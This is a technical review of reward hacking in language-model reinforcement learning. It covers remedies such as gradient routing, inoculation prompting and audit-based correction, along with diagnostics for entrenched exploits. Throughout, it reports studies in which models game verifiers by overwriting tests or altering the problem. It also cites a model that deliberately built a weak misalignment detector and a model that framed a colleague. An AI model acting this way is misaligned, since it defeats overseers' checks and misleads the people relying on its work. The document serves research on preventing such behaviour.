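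The method can fail if the policy with both adapters comes to produce only exploits, because no correct rollouts are then left to learn from. Skills from honest rollouts can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and routing often solved fewer tasks than a penalty did. Leaving out the anchor made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles, but performance fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks. Designers whose tasks are suspect may struggle to find a similar task known to be free of loopholes. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were sure to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in real training. A designer with several monitors could use the reliable ones for penalties and the patchy ones for routing.

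### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the training data contains programs that merely pass the given tests, they request code that works on those tests and fails on other inputs. After training, as Anthropic explains, users query the model with ordinary prompts. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues do much the same with a short instruction in the system prompt.

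The idea is that training changes a model most when the training data is unexpected. If a model cheats 1 percent of the time on the ordinary prompt, an example of cheating produces a gradient of size 0.99 on that behaviour's logit. If the instruction has already raised the rate to 60 percent, the gradient is 0.40. What the model learns is also tied to the instruction, so less of it should carry over when the instruction is removed. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicit more of the behaviour before training protect better against learning it. A designer can therefore compare candidate prompts on the model before training, which takes little compute.

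Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings without substantially reducing what the model learned about the task, but they tested it by fine-tuning on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so an instruction to cheat produces more cheating. The model learns less from each exploit, but it finds exploits sooner, trains on many more of them, and produces fewer honest solutions from which it could learn the task.

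Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. In the LessWrong benchmark, some inoculated runs had low exploit rates under ordinary prompts, while others learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt, which told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, also reduced coding performance the most. In the arithmetic puzzles of Ward and colleagues, inoculation reduced exploits but did not eliminate them, and inoculated models solved fewer puzzles than models trained with gradient routing. Inoculation did as well as routing when only half of the prompts had loopholes, perhaps because the other half still gave the model practice at solving puzzles honestly.

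Anthropic had better results with reinforcement learning, but on a different question, whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks goes on to behave badly elsewhere. The model did, and in one case it deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, standard training on human feedback only partly corrected this, leaving the model well behaved in chat but misaligned when programming. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed reduced the spread to other behaviour, while strictly forbidding it made things worse. A likely explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disregard instructions only when its instructions forbid cheating.

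The two results are compatible. Giving a model permission to use an exploit seems to limit what else it learns from the exploit, but doesn't reliably stop it from learning the exploit itself. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether the model kept cheating under ordinary prompts or how well it did the task, and the benchmark didn't test for sabotage. A designer who wants a model that writes working programs will also need another method.

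### Correcting the update with audits

None of the methods described so far uses information about which accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues ask what becomes possible when audits provide that information for some of those responses.

As before, $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities of correct responses and exploits, $p$ is the acceptance rate, and $g = \nabla p$ is the verifier's push on the parameters. The natural correction is to add a push against exploits, $-\lambda \nabla p_H$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This can backfire, because a policy can reduce exploits by failing more often. Projected audit correction first removes the part of the push that would change acceptance:

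$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H, \qquad P_\perp = I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

The correction $u$ is now at right angles to $g$, so it does not immediately change $p$. Since $p = p_G + p_H$, any probability it removes from exploits must go to correct responses.

Suppose a policy is correct 10 percent of the time, uses exploits 30 percent and fails 60 percent, with a separate logit for each. These are the rates of change that each correction produces, per unit of $\lambda$:

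| Correction | Exploits | Correct responses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | −0.0774 | −0.0018 | +0.0792 |
| With projection | −0.0104 | +0.0104 | 0 |

Without projection, the correction turns exploits into failures and makes even correct responses slightly rarer. Moya and colleagues saw the same thing early on in a small simulated problem with a neural policy. Projection fixes this but removes most of the correction's strength. In the example, the verifier's reward raises exploits at a rate of 0.0792, so the projected correction needs $\lambda$ above 7.6 to reverse their growth, compared with just over 1 without projection.

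Theorem 5.1 of the paper states the condition in general. Exploits become rarer and correct responses more common whenever

$$\lambda \lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H \rVert^2 > \nabla p_H^\top g,$$

that is, when the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards exploits. The theorem also bounds the hacked share $q$ over time:

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t} q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

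Here $D$ is the largest upward push that the verifier's reward ever gives to the log-odds of exploits, and $\kappa$ measures how strong the correction remains after projection. If $q$ starts at 0.5, $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 1$, the bound falls to 0.12 by $t = 3$ and levels off at 0.1. A stronger correction lowers that limit, but the bound never reaches zero while $D$ is positive.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the audits. Their labels must be correct, and at every point in training the audited set must include every exploit the policy has any chance of producing. The corrective force must also stay proportional to the hacked share as the policy changes. The verifier must accept all correct responses, because otherwise a gain in the correct responses it accepts could come with a larger loss in the correct responses it rejects.

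Full coverage is enough for the correction to work, but the correction also works if the audited exploits push the parameters in roughly the right direction for the others. A designer can estimate that direction from random audits, with the same weighting as for the hacked share, if every accepted response has some chance of being selected. Standard optimisers rescale the update after the projection, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly and the designer has to check that exploits are becoming rarer.

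Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task, where plain GRPO had left only 2.2 percent of responses correct. The final model's responses were correct 97.2 percent of the time when they audited every accepted response during training, and 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter of accepted responses. No other method covered here came as close to undoing the damage, though the model was small, the task had one known exploit, and the audits were never wrong.

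Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would still take many audits. The runs in the LessWrong benchmark sampled 51,200 responses each, 256 at each of 200 steps. If the verifier accepted half of them, the designer would need 6,400 audits, compared with the 59 that would probably reveal a hacked share of 5 percent. That many audits would be practical with a slow but complete test suite, but very expensive if a doctor had to do them. Using the same audits only to withdraw the reward from the exploits they find would do much less, because at a one-in-four audit rate an exploit would still earn 0.75 on average, far more than a failure.

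## Testing whether a policy is stuck, and getting it out

When a policy has settled on an exploit, the engineer first has to find out whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training. More compute, better exploration and a corrected reward each fix a different problem, and using the wrong one can waste an entire run.

### Scoring an example of the intended behaviour

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a simple test. Suppose a policy learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, and a human pilot lands it better. The engineer computes the training reward for both flights. If the pilot's flight earns more, the reward ranks the landings correctly and training failed to find the better one. If it earns the same or less, the problem is in the reward.

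The example doesn't have to come from a person. A script will do, or a run with a different random seed that happened to learn the task. It doesn't have to be optimal either, as long as it is clearly better than what the policy does. Ng treats a tie as a fault in the reward, but for exploits it helps to separate ties out:

| Reward for the intended behaviour | Diagnosis | First response |
|---|---|---|
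| Higher than the exploit's | The policy is trapped or undertrained | Find out which, then help it explore or keep training |
| Lower | The exploit is a winning exploit | Correct the reward |
| Equal | Chance and starting rates decide which behaviour spreads | Change the reward to break the tie |

A poor example can give the wrong answer. In the earlier walking task, standing still earned more than a beginner who soon fell, but less than half as much as a competent walker. An engineer who scored the beginner would wrongly blame the reward. A lower score is therefore convincing evidence that the reward is at fault only if the example is about as good as the task allows.

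The score should also include every part of the training objective, such as the discount factor, any length penalty and the KL penalty. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 0.2 more reward than the exploit, but the reference policy produces it once in 10,000 rollouts and the exploit once in 10. A policy that always produced the intended behaviour would have a KL divergence of 9.2 from the reference, against 2.3 for one that always used the exploit. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is 0.69 larger for the intended behaviour, which outweighs its 0.2 advantage in reward, so the exploit scores higher under the full objective.

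For language models, one example isn't enough. Ng recommends running the test on many errors and counting the results. If the scoring function causes 95 percent of a speech recogniser's mistakes, a perfect search algorithm could remove only the other 5 percent. An engineer can do the same count for code by submitting a correct program for each problem on which the policy cheats. A pass-or-fail verifier will mostly give the correct program and the cheat the same score. If it rejects some of the correct programs, it has a second fault that the exploit may have been hiding.

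### Trapped or undertrained

If the intended behaviour earns more, the next step is to check whether the policy still produces it. Before their training runs, Deng and colleagues sampled 256 responses per problem for one loophole and 1,024 for the other, to measure how often the model solved or exploited each problem. An engineer can do the same with a policy that has stopped improving. If the intended behaviour never appears, its probability is below about 1.2 percent after 256 samples and 0.3 percent after 1,024, by the arithmetic used for audits.

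That probability gives an expected waiting time. A run that samples 256 rollouts per step will produce a one-in-a-thousand behaviour about every four steps, and a one-in-a-million behaviour about every 3,900. In the first case the policy may only need more training, while in the second it is stuck for any realistic budget. Repeating the measurement at a later checkpoint also helps. If intended rollouts are becoming more common relative to exploits, the engineer has a good reason to wait. If they are becoming less common, that is weaker evidence against waiting, because in the three-behaviour race the intended behaviour declined for thousands of updates before it recovered.

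Training with other seeds is informative if the results differ. In Island Navigation, one 14-billion-parameter run reached the goal and others didn't, so the reward allowed the better policy and the failed runs had missed it by chance. If every seed fails in the same way, the engineer learns little, because the same barrier may block every run.

Entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are, is the least reliable check. Low entropy means few alternatives remain, but high entropy may reflect many ways of wording the same exploit. Counting behaviours at different sampling temperatures is more useful. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model can also edit the tests or the problem. One model cheated in 96.3 percent of responses when it always chose the most likely next token, but in 85.0 percent when it sampled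 normally. Another model's rates were nearly equal, at 60.7 and 60.0 percent. The first model's most likely answers alone would have understated how much else it could still produce.

A branch test is the most decisive check. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of the policy on demonstrations until it does the task regularly, then resumes training under the unchanged reward. In a second branch, the engineer continues training the original policy with the same amount of compute.

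- If the demonstration branch keeps doing the task and earns more than the original, which stays flat, the original was trapped.
- If both branches improve, the original was undertrained.
- If the demonstration branch drifts back to the exploit, the reward probably favours the exploit after all, or the two tie and the exploit is still ahead in frequency.

The branches must differ only in their starting point. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that run training experiments, and its bookkeeping is a good model. When the system resumes a run, it restores the optimiser and step counter along with the policy, and records the parent run and checkpoint. A branch from checkpoint 100 inherits the parent's history only up to step 100. Clearing a setting in this system resets it to its launch value, so a careless restart could undo an earlier change and ruin the comparison.

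### Helping a trapped policy

A trapped policy has to sample the better behaviour more often. If the behaviour still appears occasionally, larger groups of samples can help, since each group is more likely to include it. If it never appears, the policy needs demonstrations or an easier version of the task, such as the staged terrain and commands used to train walking robots.

Sometimes the policy has good data but can't learn from it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. They let one agent collect 100 data points on a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to run, updated it 100,000 times on them, then returned to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

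Their second experiment is more useful for diagnosis. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, so they gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same design but fresh parameters. The new agent improved rapidly and reached nearly the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate experience, and its network was the problem. An engineer with stored data can run the same test, and if the fresh network also fails, better exploration is the more promising fix.

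Nikishin and colleagues addressed this by resetting some or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives the average score over the middle half of runs.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 | 762 |

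The confidence intervals for SAC overlap, but those for the other two algorithms don't. On tasks where the bias did no harm, such as cheetah running, resets caused only brief dips in performance. Emptying the buffer as well was very damaging, because the new parameters then had nothing to learn from.

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues described a related problem called loss of plasticity, in which networks that learn a long series of tasks gradually become worse at learning new ones, even without repeated training on a small early dataset. They counter it by continually reinitialising a small fraction of the least-used units. Both problems impair the network's ability to learn and can look like entrenchment, but a policy can also be stuck on an exploit simply because it never samples anything better.

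Neither remedy transfers easily to language models. PPO and GRPO normally discard their rollouts after a few updates, so there is no buffer to learn from after a reset, and reinitialising layers would destroy much of what the model learned in pretraining. A gentler version is to return to an older checkpoint and train it on everything collected since. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot-folding contest, reports that four such rollbacks reliably freed the policy from local optima. This is one practitioner's experience, and there was no comparison run without the rollbacks.

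### When training narrows to one strategy

Reinforcement learning can also remove the alternatives that a later correction would need. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied language models whose accuracy rose for much of training and then suddenly collapsed. The collapse occurred in two model families and under five training recipes, two of which penalised the policy for moving away from a reference.

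A strategy here means a group of responses that training reinforces or suppresses together. If $U_i$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $i$ more likely, then $K_{ij} = U_i^\top U_j$ measures how much reinforcing response $j$ also reinforces response $i$. Two responses belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other, and if reinforcing any other response affects both in nearly the same way. On mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched the solution methods a person would recognise.

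Their main theorem covers GRPO and two variants of it. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\epsilon$ the clipping limit and $|\tau|$ the length of a response in tokens, and suppose that

$$\eta \ll \epsilon < 1 \ll |\tau| \ll 1/\eta \ll |\tau|^3.$$

A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and responses of 2,000 tokens satisfy this condition, since $1/\eta$ is then a million and $|\tau|^3$ is 8 billion. The theorem implies that after an initial period much shorter than $|\tau|$ updates, one strategy will very probably hold nearly all the probability for a given problem, and will keep it until about update $1/\eta$. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and an accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. The proof also treats the differences between strategies as fixed while their probabilities change, and assumes that no two strategies are exactly tied.

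Ties are unlikely because a strategy gains or loses from updates on every training problem. A method that works on many problems can become more common even on a problem where a specialised method would work better. By the same logic, an exploit that passes every test suite should have a large advantage over legitimate methods that each suit a few problems, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

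According to a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that training eventually reduces the number below this minimum, and accuracy collapses. This step is less convincing than the first, because a model with one good method for each problem can still solve them all. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it can't predict when a run will fail. Finally, the theorem requires problems to have varied answers. GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, doesn't meet that condition, so concentrating on a few strategies needn't cause a collapse there.

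As a warning sign, they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index,

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\lVert \sum_i v_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in which response $i$ would push the model's output scores. If the responses push in unrelated directions, the index is about 1. If all 16 responses in a group push the same way, it is 16. Measurements on models before training gave an alarm threshold of 1.013, which an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009 between responses would reach in a group of 16. It's a very sensitive alarm. In a GRPO run it went off early in training, well before the index surged and accuracy fell, so it indicates that concentration has begun and not when the collapse will come.

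A fixed KL penalty can fail here, as it can against an exploit, because a large enough reward advantage outweighs it. If two strategies start equally likely and one has a reward advantage of five times $\beta$, that one ends up with 99.3 percent of the probability.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, Mesh Learning, changes the training data and the objective. Another language model writes four different approaches to each problem in advance, and the policy samples a separate group of responses for each. A term added to the objective compares how much the correct responses under each approach have gained in log-probability since training began. The term has no effect if all four have gained equally. If one has gained 2 more than each of the others, its share of the softmax over those gains is 71 percent rather than 25, so the term pushes its log-probability down and the others' up.

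With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest was 56.7 percent, against 43.3 percent for the best ordinary method, a difference of about four problems out of 30. On a coding benchmark, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. The suggested approaches brought little or no improvement without the balancing term. The clearest evidence that alternatives survived is that the model's advantage grew to around 30 percentage points when it had 128 attempts at each AIME problem.

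This research concerns the loss of alternatives, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. The index can't distinguish a policy that always uses one legitimate method from one that always exploits the verifier. The balancing term also relies on the verifier to identify correct responses, so with a flawed verifier it could preserve an exploit along with the legitimate methods. The research is only indirectly relevant to entrenchment, in that a policy that still uses several methods should be easier to redirect after a correction, but nobody has tested that.

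### Repairing a wrong reward

If the exploit earns more reward than doing the task as intended, the reward has to change first, and the change has to remove the reason the exploit is rewarded.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes an agent that earned separate rewards for correct answers and for certain behaviours. By step 1,302, its reward was rising while its accuracy fell. Adjusting the reward weights only moved the exploit elsewhere, because the agent could still earn the behaviour rewards with a wrong answer. The guide's solution is to give those rewards only when the answer is correct. This prevents the exploit as long as the correctness check is sound, but a policy that rarely answers correctly then gets very little reward to learn from.

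*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a similar problem over longer runs. Patches were repeatedly added as models exploited simulated rules, but the exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

The correction can also be learned from comparisons of rollouts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designer's reward and learns an addition to it, $\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$. In each round, an evaluator compares rollouts from the policy that maximises the current reward with those from a reference policy. The method leaves the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the evaluator. Elsewhere, it tends to lower the worse rollout's reward rather than raise the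 better one's. It matched or beat the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks with far fewer comparisons, although the comparisons came from a simulated evaluator.

With a corrected reward, the engineer can continue from the current policy, roll back to an earlier checkpoint or start again. The two-behaviour example, in which the task now earns 1 and the exploit 0, shows what each costs. Suppose the run has lasted 1,000 updates at a step size of 0.4:

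| Starting point | Share of rollouts that do the task | Updates until the task is as common as the exploit | Other learning to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.1% | about 1,270 | None |
| Checkpoint at update 200 | 1% | 135 | Up to 800 updates |
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 31 | Up to 1,000 updates |

Rolling back takes the fewest updates here, at no more than 935. If the current policy still did the task in 1 percent of rollouts, continuing would take fewer. The engineer can measure this share at each saved checkpoint before choosing, which is another reason to save checkpoints often. Compared with GRPO, the plain gradient overstates the number of updates needed when a behaviour is very rare, so the order of the options is more informative than the exact counts.

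A fourth option is to fine-tune the current policy on demonstrations before resuming reinforcement learning, which can raise the task's share without giving up other progress. *IR³* (2026) proposes a version that needs no outside demonstrations. It splits the reward a model seems to follow into a clean part and a hacking part, then fine-tunes the model on its own responses that score high on the clean part and low on the hacking part. The paper's other three proposals continue reinforcement learning with the clean part alone, with a penalty on the hacking part, or with a penalty that grows whenever hacking exceeds a limit. Using the clean part alone only withdraws the exploit's reward, so it should be the weakest against an exploit that already dominates.

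### When the exploit came from fine-tuning

Rolling back to the start of reinforcement learning isn't far enough if the model learned the exploit earlier. In *Countdown-Code*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 15,600 example solutions. Roughly 1.2 percent of them cheated, but the usual filter kept these because they passed the tests. Reinforcement learning alone had not led any of the six models tested to cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned them on the examples before training them with GRPO, two Qwen models cheated in most responses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that the other four cheated little or not at all.

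With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, three smaller models started cheating later when 5 percent of the examples contained cheating than when 10 or 20 percent did. In one of the three models, cheating still reached about 80 percent at all three percentages.

Khalifa and colleagues compared remedies on the worst-affected model. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of puzzles, the best result of any remedy. Penalties during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20 percent and let performance keep improving. Even with the largest penalty, an exploit earned 0.25, which was still more than the 0 for failing. That penalty probably worked because the model could solve many of the puzzles and earn 1, which won't be true of harder tasks. A strict instruction not to touch the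 tests also reduced cheating, but the model then stopped solving any puzzles.

The form of an exploit may indicate where it came from. The fine-tuned model cheated almost entirely by overriding the tests, while a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach. This comparison involves only two models, but it takes little effort to search the fine-tuning data for the exploit a policy uses.

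Some developers do return to an earlier stage of training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, says that early experiments revealed a tendency towards reward hacking. The developers turned the cases they found into training examples for an earlier stage. They also had a separate agent attack the training environments, and repaired the environments until the agent could find no more exploits. The report says the examples improved the model's alignment, but the developers applied several measures together, so the effect of each is hard to judge.

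### A test for strong entrenchment

Whether an exploit is strongly entrenched depends on how its policy compares with other starting points under the corrected reward. A fair test would run these branches, each with the same number of rollouts after the correction:

1. Continue from the policy that uses the exploit.
2. Continue from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread.
3. Start again from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.
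4. Fine-tune the exploiting policy briefly on demonstrations, then continue.

Each branch needs several seeds, because exploit rates tend to end up either very low or very high. If the first branch catches up with the third, the exploit was only weakly entrenched. If it still exploits more than the third or does the task worse when the budget runs out, the exploit is strongly entrenched at that budget. The fourth branch then shows whether a lack of good samples was the reason. The engineer should also record how many GRPO groups contain samples with different rewards. If nearly every group in the first branch scores zero throughout, the policy is getting almost no training signal from the corrected reward, and a longer run of the same kind won't help much.

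A useful final test is to reopen the loophole briefly for a copy of each policy, because a policy that no longer exploits anything may still return to the exploit much faster than one that never learned it.

No published study seems to have run this comparison with equal compute, which is a serious gap because it would provide the most direct evidence. In the closest result, Beigi and colleagues' coding model mostly stopped using exploits after the switch to a complete test suite, but quickly resumed when the flawed reward returned. This suggests that the behaviour was weakly entrenched but the model still knew how to exploit the reward. Other successful corrections began too early to test whether an established exploit can be removed. Moya and colleagues applied their audit correction from the first round of GRPO, and Khalifa and colleagues applied penalties from the start of reinforcement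 learning. Both show that a designer can stop an exploit from taking over, which is easier than removing one that already has.

### What survives later training

More evidence exists on whether the wider effects of reward hacking survive later training, but it is mixed. In the Anthropic experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), training on human feedback only partly corrected the wider misbehaviour of models that had learned to cheat. This training didn't correct the reward on the original tasks, so the result can't show whether correcting that reward would have worked.

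In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce that misbehaviour with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most runs. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. Among models that had learned about the exploits only from synthetic documents, the worst had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 percent across the tests, largely because it framed a colleague in 65 percent of attempts at one test. Some of its misalignment may not have come from cheating, since a version trained without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned.

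In several long runs, they also saw the model learn to cheat, lose the exploit as its reward collapsed almost to zero, and then learn to cheat again more robustly. They have no explanation for this. A low exploit rate at one checkpoint is therefore not enough to conclude that the exploit is gone. The loophole was open throughout, so these runs aren't evidence that exploits persist after a correction.

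In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested persistence more directly, though they induced the behaviour with documents instead of rewards. They trained Anthropic's small Haiku model on synthetic documents claiming that Claude often hacks rewards. After a simple round of reinforcement learning on formatting, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09 percent of coding tasks, compared with 0.02 percent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Realistic later training reduced this to about zero, but subtler effects, such as telling users what they want to hear, sometimes persisted in weaker form.

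Those effects persisted more through reinforcement learning than through supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training uses responses from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own. Their explanation fits the case for demonstrations, since a policy's own samples may contain few examples of better behaviour.

They also found that some models showed little reward-seeking after supervised training, whichever documents they had read. But when later reinforcement learning encouraged hacking, the models that had read the pro-hacking documents became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. Like the coding model that resumed its exploits, these models had kept a tendency that ordinary testing didn't reveal. Documents seem less useful for preventing misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000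 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and this didn't protect them from misalignment when they later learned to hack.

Good behaviour may persist in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, supplemented an otherwise standard run at OpenAI with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of reinforcement learning without those examples. After later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it also lost much less of its good behaviour outside medicine than a model that had received no reinforcement learning. But this resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general, in which case it could protect an exploit just as well.
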